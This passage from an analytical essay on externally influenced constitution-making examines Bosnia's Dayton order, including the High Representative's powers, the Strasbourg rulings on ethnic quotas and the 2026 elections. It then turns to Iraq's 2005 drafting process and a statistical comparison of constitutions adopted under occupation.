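Events after 2006 somewhat support the defenders' view. Schwarz-Schilling came into office intending to leave decisions to Bosnians, and the Council planned to close the office in 2007. If the powers had been the main obstacle to compromise, politicians should have begun making more deals. Instead, reform slowed, and Dodik, by then prime minister of Republika Srpska, began talking about a referendum on its independence. The Council postponed the closure and in 2008 set five objectives and two conditions for it, known as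 "5+2". Critics can reply, however, that the office never closed, so leaders could still expect it to step in.

The largest reforms also fit neither argument neatly. Under Ashdown, Bosnian parliaments voted to merge the Entities' armies and set up a single system of indirect taxation. Bosnian leaders negotiated these changes themselves, but under heavy pressure from Ashdown, who could dismiss them. Many also wanted closer ties with NATO and the European Union.

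The High Representative's powers had limits. In October 2007 Miroslav Lajčák, who then held the office, changed the voting rules so that ministers could no longer stop the central government by staying away. Bosnian Serb leaders threatened to leave the state institutions, and the central government's chairman resigned. Lajčák then accepted an interpretation that softened the change. The High Representative's decrees worked best when western governments were united and local leaders believed those governments would support the decrees.

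### The constituent peoples decision

The first major conflict over the meaning of the state constitution arose from the Entities' constitutions. Republika Srpska's constitution described the Entity as the state of the Serb people and all its citizens, while the Federation's named only Bosniaks and Croats as constituent peoples. In February 1998 the Bosniak leader, Alija Izetbegović, asked the Constitutional Court to decide whether these clauses were compatible with the state constitution, whose preamble lists Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs together.

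The court ruled in July 2000, by five votes to four, that all three peoples were constituent throughout Bosnia, so neither Entity could belong to some of them more than to others. The majority treated the preamble as binding law and also relied on population figures. Before the war, Serbs made up 54 per cent of the people in what became Republika Srpska. In 1997 they made up about 97 per cent. The court reasoned that a constitution naming one people as owners of the territory would help preserve the results of ethnic expulsion.

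The two Bosniak and three foreign judges formed the majority, and both Serb and both Croat judges dissented. The ruling therefore depended on the foreign judges whom the Dayton drafters had put on the court. The dissenters had a serious argument, because the state constitution itself ties each seat in the presidency to one Entity. The majority answered that these rules were narrow exceptions that the Entities could not extend.

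Politicians from the main parties partly agreed on how to carry out the decision, and in April 2002 Petritsch imposed the amendments that the Entity parliaments had failed to pass. The government of Republika Srpska would have eight Serb, five Bosniak and three Croat ministers, and the Federation's would have eight Bosniak, five Croat and three Serb. Each people also received a veto in both Entities. Under the decision, neither Entity belonged to any one people, but carrying it out spread ethnic quotas to institutions that had not had them. This gave minorities in each Entity some protection, but it also gave more politicians a stake in the quota system.

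### Strasbourg and the excluded candidates

The ethnic quotas for the presidency and the House of Peoples also conflicted with the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2006 the Constitutional Court declined to use the Convention against the quotas. It reasoned that the Convention applied in Bosnia because the constitution provided for it, so the Convention could not override the constitution.

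Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, went to the European Court of Human Rights to challenge the rules on who could stand for the House of Peoples and the presidency. Both were prominent in public life, and the election commission had confirmed in writing that Finci could not stand because of his origin. On 22 December 2009 the court's Grand Chamber ruled in their favour in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*. It found the House of Peoples rules discriminatory by 14 votes to 3 and the presidency rules discriminatory by 16 to 1.

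The court accepted that the quotas had served a legitimate purpose in 1995, when the drafters needed the warring parties to agree and could not include everyone. But Bosnia had since joined the Council of Europe and promised to review its election rules. The court did not require Bosnia to abolish power-sharing, since other forms of it could protect the three peoples without wholly excluding everyone else.

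Judge Giovanni Bonello dissented from the whole ruling. He doubted that the danger of renewed conflict had passed, and thought judges far from Bosnia should not disturb the arrangement that had ended the war. His worry is reasonable about vetoes in general, but it is harder to see how a Roma or Jewish candidate in an otherwise unchanged election would have endangered the peace.

Four later rulings dealt with other people whom the rules excluded:

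- Azra Zornić described herself simply as a citizen of Bosnia and refused to declare membership of any of the three peoples. She won in July 2014, with one judge dissenting in part.
- Samir Šlaku, a member of the Albanian minority, won unanimously in May 2016.
- Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak doctor living in Srebrenica, could not run for the presidency because Srebrenica is in Republika Srpska, where voters elect only a Serb member. He won unanimously in June 2016.
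- Svetozar Pudarić, a Serb living in the Federation, won unanimously in December 2020 on the same ground as Pilav.

The Pilav and Pudarić cases matter for the argument about self-interest because both men belonged to constituent peoples and the rule that excluded them came from the leaders at Dayton. Protecting Serbs as a group does not require excluding a Serb who lives in Sarajevo.

### Kovačević and the right to vote

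The next case came from Slaven Kovačević, a voter who lived in the Federation and held Bosnian and Croatian citizenship, according to Law and Pluralism's *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*. He complained that the rules on ethnicity and residence had prevented him from voting for the candidates he preferred in 2022. A voter in the Federation cannot, for example, vote for the Serb member of the presidency. The earlier applicants had mainly complained that they could not stand for election, according to Strasbourg Observers (2025), a legal blog.

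N1's *European Court overturns initial ruling in Kovacevic v. Bosnia case* (2025) reports that a Chamber of the Strasbourg court ruled for Kovačević in August 2023 by six votes to one. The ruling had wider implications than the earlier ones because Bosnia could let Sejdić stand by adding a category of candidates, but to let everyone vote for every member of the presidency, it would have to abandon separate elections in the two Entities.

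The Grand Chamber took over the case and declared it inadmissible on 25 June 2025. It found that Kovačević had abused the right to apply to the court and that he did not qualify as a victim of the rules. The European Court of Human Rights' *Publication of the complete text of the judgment concerning Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) explains that his claims aimed to change Bosnia's constitutional system in general, whereas an applicant must show direct personal harm. The vote on abuse was 16 to 1, according to a defence of the ruling on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for constitutional lawyers. Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers, says that two of its members acted for the High Representative in the case.

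A critic on Verfassungsblog (2025) objected that the Chamber had already decided the case on its merits, and that the new ruling left it unclear how closely the court would examine second chambers in future. The Grand Chamber declined to decide whether Bosnia's rules were fair to voters, and the judgments for the excluded candidates still bind Bosnia. In October 2026 international observers again reported, in ODIHR's *Genuine competition in Bosnia and Herzegovina’s elections in fragmented political environment* (2026), that discriminatory restrictions based on ethnicity and residence limited the right to vote and stand.

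### Why the quotas survive

Bosnia must amend its constitution to carry out these rulings, but three delegates from any one people in the House of Peoples can block an amendment. The parties that control those delegates would have to vote for more competition for their own posts. Roma and Jewish citizens are too few to punish them at an election if they refuse.

The April package of 2006, which American mediators helped negotiate, came closest to achieving wider reform. It would have replaced the three-member presidency with a president and two vice-presidents, elected by parliament, who would take turns as president. The central government would have gained a proper prime minister. The House of Representatives would have grown to 87 members, and the House of Peoples would have lost most of its powers but kept the ethnic veto. Leaders of most of the large parties, including Dodik, supported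 the package.

On 26 April 2006 the House of Representatives voted 26 to 16 in favour of the package of constitutional amendments, two votes short of the required two-thirds. Haris Silajdžić's Party for Bosnia and Herzegovina, which wanted a stronger central state, opposed the package because it left the Entities' veto in place. A group of Croat deputies who had broken with their party's leaders opposed it because they thought it would weaken the protection of Croats. Silajdžić won the Bosniak seat in the presidency that October after campaigning against the package.

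The package failed because the amendment rule let 16 deputies with incompatible aims block it, though none of them much liked the existing constitution. It did not fail simply because the quotas' main beneficiaries voted to protect them. Some of those beneficiaries supported the package, though it would have left much of the system intact, and some of its opponents thought it too timid. An amendment that removed the quotas themselves would be harder to pass, because it would also need the consent of the delegates in the House of Peoples who owe their seats to those quotas.

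In later negotiations, the largest Croat party, HDZ, agreed in principle to admit other candidates but wanted electoral changes in return. Any voter in the Federation may vote for the Croat member of the presidency, and HDZ complained that Bosniak voters had repeatedly elected Željko Komšić over its candidates. Bosniak parties refused to give HDZ the guarantee it wanted. The European Union at first made compliance with *Sejdić and Finci* a condition for bringing its association agreement with Bosnia into force, but it dropped the condition after talks collapsed in 2014, and the agreement took effect in 2015.

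Bosnia has amended the Dayton constitution only once. In 2009 parliament added an article on Brčko, a self-governing district in the north, that gave the district access to the Constitutional Court. The amendment did not take a seat or a veto from any of the three peoples.

Under the theory of self-enforcing constitutions, the quotas are the most stable part of the text because every party able to remove them benefits from them. Such rules can last even when they are unjust to people outside the bargain.

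### Dodik and the crime of disobedience

Christian Schmidt, a former German minister, became High Representative in August 2021. The Steering Board had chosen him without an endorsement from the Security Council, and Russia and the leaders of Republika Srpska denied that he held the office lawfully. He used the Bonn powers more actively than his recent predecessors. Just after the polls closed in the October 2022 election, he changed the rules for choosing delegates to the Federation's upper house. In 2024 he imposed a law that introduced ballot scanners and electronic voter identification.

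In June 2023 the assembly of Republika Srpska passed two laws, one to stop the Entity from applying Constitutional Court decisions and the other to stop its official gazette from publishing the High Representative's decisions. Schmidt annulled both laws and made defiance of his decisions a crime. Dodik, by then president of Republika Srpska, signed decrees to bring them into force anyway. In February 2025 the state court sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years. An appeal panel upheld the sentence in August. He paid a fine instead of serving the prison term, but lost the presidency.

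Dodik's supporters could point out that a foreign official had written the law that made it a crime to disobey his own orders, and that a High Representative had imposed the law creating the court that tried him. These are fair objections to the Bonn powers, and few European democracies would accept such an offence. But Dodik was also trying to exempt half the country from its constitutional court, and any federal state would probably have had to respond. A Bosnian law already made it an offence to disobey the Constitutional Court, and it would have been a sounder basis for the case.

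The conviction removed Dodik from office, but his party remained strong. In the election of 4 October 2026, the first without his name on the ballot, its candidate for president of Republika Srpska, Savo Minić, led with 52 per cent in a nearly complete count. The party also came first in the Entity's assembly with about 39 per cent, while its nearest rival had 14 per cent (The Levant Files' *Bosnia Votes* (2026)).

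### The dispute over Schmidt's successor

Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026, and the Steering Board met in Sarajevo the next month to replace him. Its members could not agree after two days of talks, according to Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026). *Europe and US clash over name* (Spahic, 2026) reported that the United States insisted on Antonio Zanardi Landi, an Italian diplomat. Italy and America's traditional partners outside Europe supported him. The leading European governments preferred René Troccaz, a French diplomat. *Upravni odbor PIC-a i dalje bez odluke o novom visokom predstavniku* (Mavrak, 2026) explained in July that they believed he would better represent the European Union's interests in Bosnia.

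This was an argument among outsiders about whose representative would hold power over Bosnians, and Bosnian voters had no part in it. The European governments, like the Americans, were defending their own interests, though the European position is understandable because Bosnia has applied to join the European Union and will need to meet its standards.

On 30 June the Board's ambassadors named Louis Crishock, Schmidt's American principal deputy, as acting High Representative from 1 July. In the statement published in Federalna's *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH* (2026), they confirmed the legal force of earlier decisions and promised to act if anyone tried to undermine them. They also said Crishock would act under the Council's political leadership, with explicit authorisations and guidelines from the Board. This wording seems to give him less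 freedom than Schmidt had, since governments that cannot agree on a candidate may also struggle to agree on a dismissal.

The ambassadors had hoped to choose a permanent successor by 14 July. That day, they recorded without objection that Crishock would continue (Federalna's *Ambasadori UO PIC-a* (2026)). In October, Šajinović argued in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći* (2026) that no future High Representative would have real power without the joint support of the foreign governments. The retreat of 2007 suggests this is right. Crishock was still acting High Representative on 2 December 2026.

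### What the 2026 elections changed

In October, the Social Democrat Denis Bećirović kept the Bosniak seat on the three-member presidency, and Željka Cvijanović, of Dodik's party, kept the Serb seat. Darijana Filipović of HDZ replaced Komšić as the Croat member. The new presidency took office on 16 November, as reported in Sarajevo Times' *The new Presidency of Bosnia and Herzegovina began its Mandate* (2026).

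Filipović's victory gives HDZ the seat it had long complained of losing to Bosniak votes. The party may now push less hard to change the election law, but it also has less to gain from a deal that would admit other candidates, because it has shown it can win under the present rules.

The largest nationalist parties did well in the parliamentary elections. tportal's *Izbori u BiH* (2026) judged that the Social Democrats and their partners had little chance of staying in government, and put turnout at just over 40 per cent, the lowest since the war. Another count put it at about 42 per cent. Many Bosniaks split their votes, choosing Bećirović over Bakir Izetbegović, the wartime president's son, for the presidency but putting Izetbegović's party first for parliament.

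The parties had still not formed governments at every level when the Council's political directors met in Sarajevo at the start of December. According to dnevnik.ba's *Brzo formiranje vlasti i rješavanje pitanja državne imovine ključni za napredak BiH* (2026), Crishock urged the parties to hurry and called a law on state property an urgent obligation. Deciding who owns the land and buildings that Bosnia inherited from Yugoslavia was one of the conditions set in 2008 for closing the High Representative's office. The politicians who most want the office closed have had eighteen years to help meet that condition, but a state law would require Republika Srpska to give up its claim to all such property on its territory.

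The assembly of Republika Srpska demanded that the foreign judges leave the Constitutional Court. An ordinary law could now change how those judges are chosen, but both chambers of the state parliament would have to pass it.

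## Iraq 2004–05: local authors working to an occupier's timetable

An elected assembly wrote Iraq's constitution, which was the only one of the five put to a national referendum. The United States therefore could not dictate the text the way it largely had in Japan. It had more influence over the procedure, especially the deadlines, and the procedure helped determine which Iraqis took part in the bargaining.

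An American-led coalition overthrew Saddam Hussein in April 2003. His Baath Party government had favoured Sunni Arabs, who make up perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of Iraqis. Shia Arabs are the majority. The Kurds had run their own affairs in the north since the early 1990s, with American aircraft protecting them. The Coalition Provisional Authority, led by the American diplomat L. Paul Bremer, then governed the country. In July 2003 it set up a Governing Council of 25 Iraqis, in which returned exiles and Kurdish party leaders had the main roles. The Council's decisions became law only if Bremer signed them.

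### Sistani demands an election

Bremer planned to have an unelected assembly write the constitution and voters approve it before the occupation ended. In late June 2003 Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's most prominent Shia cleric, rejected this plan in a fatwa, or religious ruling. He ruled that the occupiers had no right to appoint the authors, so Iraqis must elect them and then vote on what they wrote. As Feldman and Martinez report in *Constitutional Politics and Text in the New Iraq* (2006), he objected partly because he worried that the Americans would impose a constitution as they had in Japan. He also wanted an assembly that reflected the Shia majority, so elections served both his democratic principle and his community's interest.

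Feldman advised Bremer's administration and the drafters of the interim constitution. Roman Martinez worked for Bremer, then the White House, then the American ambassador. Their account is therefore well informed but not neutral.

United Nations experts thought an election would take nine to twelve months to organise. If Bremer had kept to his original sequence, the occupation would have lasted nearly two years. He and the Council spent months looking for a way around the fatwa before giving in on 15 November 2003. Under the new plan, the Council would write an interim constitution, the occupation would end by 30 June 2004, and an elected assembly would then write the permanent text.

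The handover would now come four months before President George W. Bush stood for re-election. Feldman and Martinez attribute the hurry to the American wish for a government that other countries would recognise as sovereign. The political theorist Andrew Arato presumed that the election had shaped the American deadlines. Both motives favoured an early date, so the date alone doesn't show which mattered more. According to Inside Justice's *Iraq*, France wanted a constitution even sooner. It complained that the six-month deadline defended by Secretary of State Colin Powell was too long and proposed one month.

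### The interim constitution

The Council called its interim constitution the Transitional Administrative Law (TAL) to avoid openly breaching the fatwa. A committee under Adnan Pachachi, a former foreign minister, began work on it but soon got stuck on how much autonomy the Kurds should have. In January 2004 Bremer negotiated draft clauses on federalism with the Kurds himself. Pachachi's aide Feisal al-Istrabadi, an Iraqi-American lawyer, worked out most of the rest with American officials and Salem Chalabi, the nephew of a leading exile politician. The Council received a draft of 64 articles in mid-February, agreed on a final version on 1 March and signed it a week later.

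American officials drafted part of this text, but Iraqi politicians changed it substantially in the last two weeks. The Shia Islamist parties obtained a ban on laws that contradicted Islam and a promise that Shia provinces could later form regions. Feldman and Martinez trace the main principles (democracy, Islam, federalism, pluralism and human rights) to a 1992 meeting of Saddam's opponents. This is good evidence that the Americans did not invent them, though the opposition movement that adopted them had American support.

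The TAL also set the procedure for writing the permanent constitution. An elected National Assembly had to finish a draft by 15 August 2005, and voters would decide on it by 15 October. The Assembly could extend the process by up to six months if it acted by 1 August. If it missed the deadline, it would dissolve and the country would hold new elections.

At the last minute the Kurds secured another rule, under which the constitution would fail if two-thirds of the voters in any three of the eighteen provinces rejected it, even if most Iraqis voted for it. The Kurds governed three provinces. Sistani objected strongly, but the Shia parties persuaded him to let them sign.

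### What the Security Council permitted

The UN Security Council never expressly lifted the Hague rule that protects an occupied country's existing laws, but it passed three resolutions on Iraq that allowed for a new constitution.

The UN Security Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers in resolution 1483 of May 2003 and told them to obey the Hague and Geneva rules. It also asked them to create conditions in which Iraqis could freely choose their political future, which they could hardly do while preserving Saddam's institutions. In resolution 1511 that October, it declared that the Governing Council embodied Iraq's sovereignty, although Bremer held most of the power, and invited the Governing Council to submit a timetable for a constitution and elections.

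In resolution 1546 of June 2004, the Security Council endorsed the end of the occupation and the plan for an elected assembly to write the constitution. Kurdish leaders wanted the resolution to endorse the Transitional Administrative Law (TAL) as well. Sistani wrote to the Council to object, and the Council left the TAL out.

Many international lawyers accept that the Security Council can release an occupier from the Hague rule. On that view, the resolutions strongly support the 2005 constitution, which Iraqis adopted after the occupation had formally ended, but give weaker support to the TAL. The TAL's signatories owed their positions to Bremer, and it controlled how their elected successors could write the permanent text, though its defenders could say that it was temporary and that Iraqis signed it.

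### Arato's criticism

Arato thought that a country leaving dictatorship could benefit from an interim constitution. In Hungary and South Africa, the old rulers and their opponents negotiated temporary rules before any free election. Voters had not chosen these negotiators, so the negotiators had to earn acceptance by including all the main political forces, letting the public follow the talks at important points, and taking existing law seriously. A good interim constitution would then restrain whoever held power, prepare for a legitimate election, and let people try out rules before making them permanent.

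In his view, the TAL failed on every count. The Governing Council had members from each ethnic and religious group but left out Arab nationalist parties, the more radical Shia and many Sunni organisations. The drafters kept the final text secret until the signing. Nobody could amend it before the election, and afterwards an amendment would need three-quarters of the Assembly and all three members of a presidency council.

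Arato's most interesting objection was to the provincial veto, which allowed three small provinces, with roughly a tenth of the country's voters, to defeat the permanent constitution. The TAL would then stay in force while a new Assembly tried again, and this could happen any number of times. The Kurds liked the interim rules and so had a reason to keep rejecting permanent ones, which gave them a strong bargaining position even if they never used the veto.

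Arato did not think occupation had made all this inevitable. West Germany's delegates had bargained freely under foreign rule, and UN officials had proposed more open procedures for Iraq, but the Americans rejected those proposals.

Some of what Arato feared did not happen. He expected Iyad Allawi, the interim prime minister, to win the January 2005 election by manipulating it, but Allawi's list won only 40 of the 275 seats. He also thought a Shia majority might repudiate the TAL, but the majority mostly kept to it. He was right about the voting system, though. UN advisers had chosen to treat the whole country as one electoral district, so an area where few people voted would elect few members. Separate lists for each province would have guaranteed seats to Sunni areas even if turnout was low.

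### An assembly almost without Sunni Arabs

Most Sunni Arabs did not vote in the election of 30 January 2005. Their leaders had called a boycott because of the foreign troops, and insurgents threatened anyone who voted. *Iraq's Constitutional Process II* (Morrow 2005) reports that only 17 Sunni Arabs won seats. The main Shia alliance took 140 and the Kurdish list 75. Jonathan Morrow worked with the negotiators in Baghdad for the United States Institute of Peace, which the US Congress funds, but he is highly critical of American policy.

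In May the Assembly appointed a drafting committee of 55 members. The Americans pressed it to include more Sunni Arabs, and in June it agreed to add 15 from outside the Assembly. Feldman and Martinez write that the new members had full voting rights, but Morrow says they had no vote, and that the committee promised to decide by consensus so that the existing members could not outvote them. The new members first attended on 8 July. Gunmen killed one of them on 19 July, and the rest stayed away until 25 July.

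The Shia and Kurdish parties still had to consider the provincial veto. Sunni Arabs probably formed a majority in three provinces, so the rule the Kurds had demanded for their own protection could now defeat a constitution they wanted.

### Holding the drafters to 15 August

On 31 July the committee's chairman, the Shia cleric Humam Hamoudi, told members that he wanted another month. Senior Kurdish negotiators, several Shia officials and most of the important civil society groups also favoured an extension. The American ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, met the party leaders to urge them to finish on time. Morrow considers American pressure the main reason that the Assembly did not request an extension by the 1 August deadline.

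The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, found the fixation on the 15 August deadline odd, since it came from a document that the Iraqi prime minister, Ibrahim al-Jaafari, had almost refused to sign. But officials in Washington had come to see a permanent constitution as proof of success and a step toward bringing troops home. Brown (2005) adds in *Constitution Drafting Update* that Iraq's own leaders had also centred their efforts at political reconstruction on writing a constitution.

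On 8 August the leaders of the two main Kurdish parties and the two main Shia parties took over the negotiations. Committee members called the leaders' private meetings "the kitchen". The leaders seldom invited the Sunni negotiators, and no women or representatives of the smaller minorities took part. The committee's draft had named eight minorities. The leaders replaced this list with wording that left out the Armenians and the Shabak, a small northern community, without consulting either group.

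For about two weeks, the Americans acted as supervisors, brokers and drafters. Khalilzad regularly attended meetings, and several of the early ones took place at his embassy. On 12 August the embassy circulated its own English version of the draft, with proposed changes on federalism, the courts, human rights and the treatment of former Baath Party members. American officials also typed up drafts and translated changes into Arabic, according to a press report that Elkins and colleagues cite.

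The drafters missed the deadline anyway. On the evening of 15 August the Assembly amended the TAL to give them another week. Its leaders then announced two more delays, apparently without a formal amendment, and presented a text on 28 August. Critics argued that the Assembly should have dissolved, which would have allowed Sunni Arabs to take part in electing a new one. American officials, who had opposed a long extension when it was clearly lawful, encouraged these short ones even though their legality was doubtful.

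Ordinary Iraqis had little chance to influence the draft. An outreach office had collected about 150,000 submissions by 15 August, but only about 10,000 came from Sunni Arab areas, all from Fallujah. The office could not get a report to the committee before 13 August, by which time the party leaders had settled most of the text.

### Who gained from the main clauses

The clauses on regions caused the most conflict. They protected the Kurds' existing self-rule and let other provinces combine into regions with similar powers after a local referendum. Regional law would prevail over federal law except on a short list of federal subjects. The Supreme Council for the Islamic Revolution in Iraq (SCIRI), a Shia party, hoped for a region of nine southern provinces, where it was well organised. Sunni Arabs feared that the country would break up and leave them with the part that had little oil.

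Under the oil clauses, the federal government manages existing fields together with the provinces and regions that produce the oil, and revenue goes to the whole country. The drafters implied that regions would control new fields. This favoured the Kurds, who had the most developed regional government. The Americans had wanted central control of the entire industry, so the clauses are poor evidence that they wrote their own economic interests into the constitution.

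The TAL had made Islam "a source" of legislation, and the Shia Islamists now wanted it to be "the source". The parties settled on "a fundamental source". No law may contradict the established provisions of Islam, but the Kurds and secular Arabs, with American support, kept parallel bans on laws that contradict democracy or basic rights. The constitution also calls for experts in Islamic law on the Supreme Court. The parties could not agree on how to choose them and left this to a later law, which needs a two-thirds majority in parliament.

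Another clause lets Iraqis follow their own religious rules on marriage, divorce and inheritance. In December 2003 the Governing Council had tried to replace the 1959 civil family code with religious law, but Bremer refused to sign, a veto that no American held by 2005. Women's groups feared that families would pressure women into choosing religious rules that gave them less protection.

The Americans and their Iraqi allies had more success in securing seats for women in parliament. The Transitional Administrative Law had set a target of at least a quarter of the seats. Shia Islamists tried to drop the target, and then to phase it out after two elections, but the Kurds and secular parties objected and the target stayed. Few of the men negotiating in August stood to gain from reserving seats for women, so the provision resembles the equality clause in Japan, except that local politicians did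 more to secure it.

At least one politician, the Kurdish leader and then president Jalal Talabani, seems to have protected his own job. The Shia parties wanted a single, mostly ceremonial president, but Talabani refused to accept too great a loss of power. The parties agreed to keep the three-member presidency, with a veto over legislation, for exactly one parliamentary term, which suited Talabani because he expected to serve only one more. Feldman and Martinez also attribute the compromise to the wider dispute over limits on majority rule.

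De-Baathification, the removal of Baath Party members from public life, began as an American decree in May 2003. The constitution banned the party and kept the commission that decided whom to exclude. Many Iraqis had good reason to fear Saddam's officials. But Shia and Kurdish politicians also had their own reason to keep the policy, because it let them exclude rivals, many of them Sunni Arabs. In 2010 the commission's successor barred hundreds of candidates from a parliamentary election.

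American influence depended on Iraqi allies. On 25 August President Bush telephoned SCIRI's leader, Abdul Aziz al-Hakim. Morrow describes the call as part of an effort to win concessions for Sunni Arabs, but saw no softening in SCIRI's position. Feldman and Martinez say Bush also asked for religious freedom, which the final text protects. The Kurds and secular parties also wanted religious freedom, but the Kurds sided with Hakim on federalism.

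### A late promise and a narrow result

In early October the Shia and Kurdish majority in the Assembly tried to weaken the provincial veto by ruling that a province could reject the constitution only with two-thirds of its registered voters, while a simple majority of those who voted could approve it nationally. The UN, which had nothing obvious to gain, objected, and the Assembly reversed the decision within days. Outside pressure had stopped local politicians from rigging the ratification rules.

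Khalilzad kept looking for Sunni support. Days before the vote he brokered a promise that the next parliament would set up a committee to review the constitution and propose amendments under an easier procedure. The Iraqi Islamic Party, a moderate Sunni group, then backed the text, but most other Sunni organisations still opposed it.

On 15 October 2005 more than 78 per cent of voters approved the constitution. The results differed sharply by province:

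| Province | Share voting no |
|---|---|
| Anbar | 97% |
| Salahaddin | 82% |
| Ninewa | 55% |
| Diyala | 49% |
| Kirkuk | 37% |
| Baghdad | 22% |
| Each of the other twelve | under 6% |

More than two-thirds of voters in two provinces voted no, and the same result in a third province would have defeated the constitution. In Ninewa, this would have required 83,283 voters to switch from yes to no. Some observers credit the promised review with keeping Ninewa below the threshold. That is possible, since the province had many Sunni Arab voters, but it also had large Kurdish and Christian communities, and nobody knows how many people the promise persuaded.

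### Would more time have helped?

Feldman and Martinez argue that the Americans mostly helped Iraqis reach compromises rather than imposing them, and they list Arato among the writers who overstate American influence. Their best evidence is the constitution's content, which became more Islamic as Iraqis gained more control over the process. The Bush administration had hoped for something like Turkish secularism, and before the war it would have been astonished to learn that the constitution would forbid laws contrary to Islam.

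This is a good reply to the charge that Washington dictated the text, but Arato objected mainly to the procedure. Outsiders can influence an outcome by deciding who negotiates and for how long, even if they dislike some of the resulting clauses.

Feldman and Martinez report that American officials believed party leaders would not bargain seriously until the deadline was close. A long extension would also have delayed the December election and kept Sunni Arabs out of parliament for longer. SCIRI would not give up its demand for regions in any case. Feldman himself had publicly criticised the refusal to extend the talks.

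Morrow thinks that more time might have changed Sunni opinion. Of the Sunni Arabs interviewed in July, 52 per cent expected federalism to divide Iraq and 47 per cent expected it to cause civil war. Many Shia had held similar views a year earlier but had since become more favourable to federalism. Some Sunni negotiators privately accepted certain forms of it but could not yet persuade their supporters. Morrow admits that the gap might have been too wide to close even with unlimited time, and doubts that any different text would have satisfied everyone.

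Morrow has the slightly better argument about the extension. Nobody can be confident that an extension would have produced an agreement, but it would have given the Sunni members more than a month and spared the Assembly the accusation of breaking the law. His suggestion that the flawed process was already leading to more violence is harder to judge, because the insurgency had begun two years earlier.

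### The review and the text in 2026

Sunni parties took part in the December 2005 election and won close to 60 seats. Parliament set up the review committee the following year. Kfoury's *The Struggle for Iraq's Constitution* records that parliament extended the committee's four-month mandate to a year, which ended without a single proposed amendment. By 2008, when Hiltermann's *Iraq's Constitutional Process Goes Awry* appeared, the committee had missed several deadlines. It delivered a final report in 2009, but parliament never put amendments to a referendum.

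Even the easier procedure required a majority of all members of parliament and then a referendum, in which two-thirds of the voters in any three provinces could block the amendments. The Kurds could therefore stop any change that weakened the regions, which was what most Sunni Arabs wanted. Sunni Arabs had narrowly failed to use the same provincial veto against the constitution itself in 2005.

American combat troops left at the end of 2011, though some returned in 2014 to help fight the Islamic State group. The constitution has outlasted a civil war, the group's seizure of much of the north and west, and a Kurdish vote for independence in 2017. Morrow argues in a later chapter, *Deconstituting Mesopotamia*, that the drafters wrote into the constitution a break-up of the country that was already well advanced. This fits Kurdistan better than the south, where no province has joined a new region.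 SCIRI's Shia rivals had never much liked the idea of a new region, and once Shia parties led the government in Baghdad, they had less reason to weaken it.

Much of the constitution still depends on laws that parliament has not passed. In 2026 Iraq's Noon news agency listed the laws on oil and gas, the Supreme Court and the Federation Council (a planned second chamber for the regions and provinces) among those that had stalled for years. Without a federal oil law, Baghdad and the Kurds each acted on their own reading of the constitution's ambiguous clauses until the Supreme Court struck down the Kurdish region's oil law in 2022. The drafters had left these questions open so they could finish in August 2005. Parliament did act on family law, amending the 1959 code in January 2025 so that couples can choose Shia religious rules.

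Iraq has never amended the constitution. In October 2026 Faiq Zaidan, head of the Supreme Judicial Council, called for a review of its provisions, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. The president of the Supreme Court, Munther Ibrahim Hussein, said the proposal was important and deserved study, the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria reported. Neither judge can start an amendment. The parties that can would have to agree on the questions their predecessors avoided in 2005.

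## What the statistics on occupations and imposed reforms show

Five countries are too few to show what outside drafting usually does. Japan was richer and more united than Iraq, for instance, and either difference might explain why its constitution has worked better. Scholars have therefore compared much larger numbers of occupations, reforms and overthrown governments. They mostly measure results, such as whether occupiers reproduced their own institutions, how long the new rules lasted, and whether the country became richer or more democratic. These results are only indirect evidence of whether the outside powers acted out of self-interest.

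### Forty-two constitutions

Elkins and colleagues built the main dataset on constitutions written under occupation. They started with about 1,600 disputes between states since 1816 that an existing conflict database listed as reaching at least the level of an occupation. After reading about each one, they identified 107 occupations of 59 countries. They then compared the dates of these occupations with their own chronology of the world's constitutions from 1789 to 2005.

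Only 26 of the occupations led to a new constitution, but some led to several, for a total of 42. Countries adopted 30 of these during the occupation and 12 within three years of its end. Three occupiers account for most of them: the Soviet Union for 14, the United States for nine and France for eight. Elkins and colleagues conclude that a few powers write constitutions as a strategy, while most occupiers leave the existing text alone. They cannot tell whether those occupiers were respecting local wishes or did not care.

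Of the five countries in the earlier sections, only Japan and Iraq are on the list. The rule that a country must have been independent beforehand excludes Cuba, and may also explain why West Germany, a new state in 1949, is missing. Bosnia's foreign troops belonged to a multinational force and arrived after the constitution was agreed.

The three-year rule also brings in some constitutions written by the occupier's enemies. The list gives Germany as the occupier for France's 1946 constitution and France as the occupier for Mexico's 1867 constitution, although in both cases the occupying army had left and its opponents were in power. It also gives Bolivia as the occupier of Paraguay in the 1870s, when the foreign army there was mainly Brazilian. With only 42 cases, errors like these can affect the averages.

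### Do occupiers copy their own constitutions?

Elkins and colleagues recorded which of 92 rights provisions each constitution contained, such as a ban on the death penalty. For any two constitutions, let *a* be the number of provisions that both contain and *d* the number that both omit. Let *b* be the number that only the first contains, and *c* the number that only the second contains. Their measure of similarity, Pearson's phi, is

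*φ* = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*)).

It equals 1 if the two texts match on every provision and −1 if each contains exactly what the other omits.

Suppose there are only ten provisions. Two constitutions share four of them, both omit another four, and each has one that the other lacks. Phi is then (16 − 1) / √(5 × 5 × 5 × 5), or 0.6. Suppose instead that they share eight provisions and each has one that the other lacks. They still agree on eight out of ten, but phi is (0 − 1) / √(9 × 9 × 1 × 1), or about −0.11. Phi is negative because eight is the lowest agreement possible between two texts that each contain nine of the ten provisions.

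Elkins and colleagues could compare 33 of the 42 occupation constitutions with the occupier's own constitution. The average similarity score for these pairs was −0.28, compared with −0.35 for all pairs among the 565 constitutions in their data. The standard deviation was 0.15, so occupied countries' constitutions were about half a standard deviation closer to their occupiers' than the average pair were to each other.

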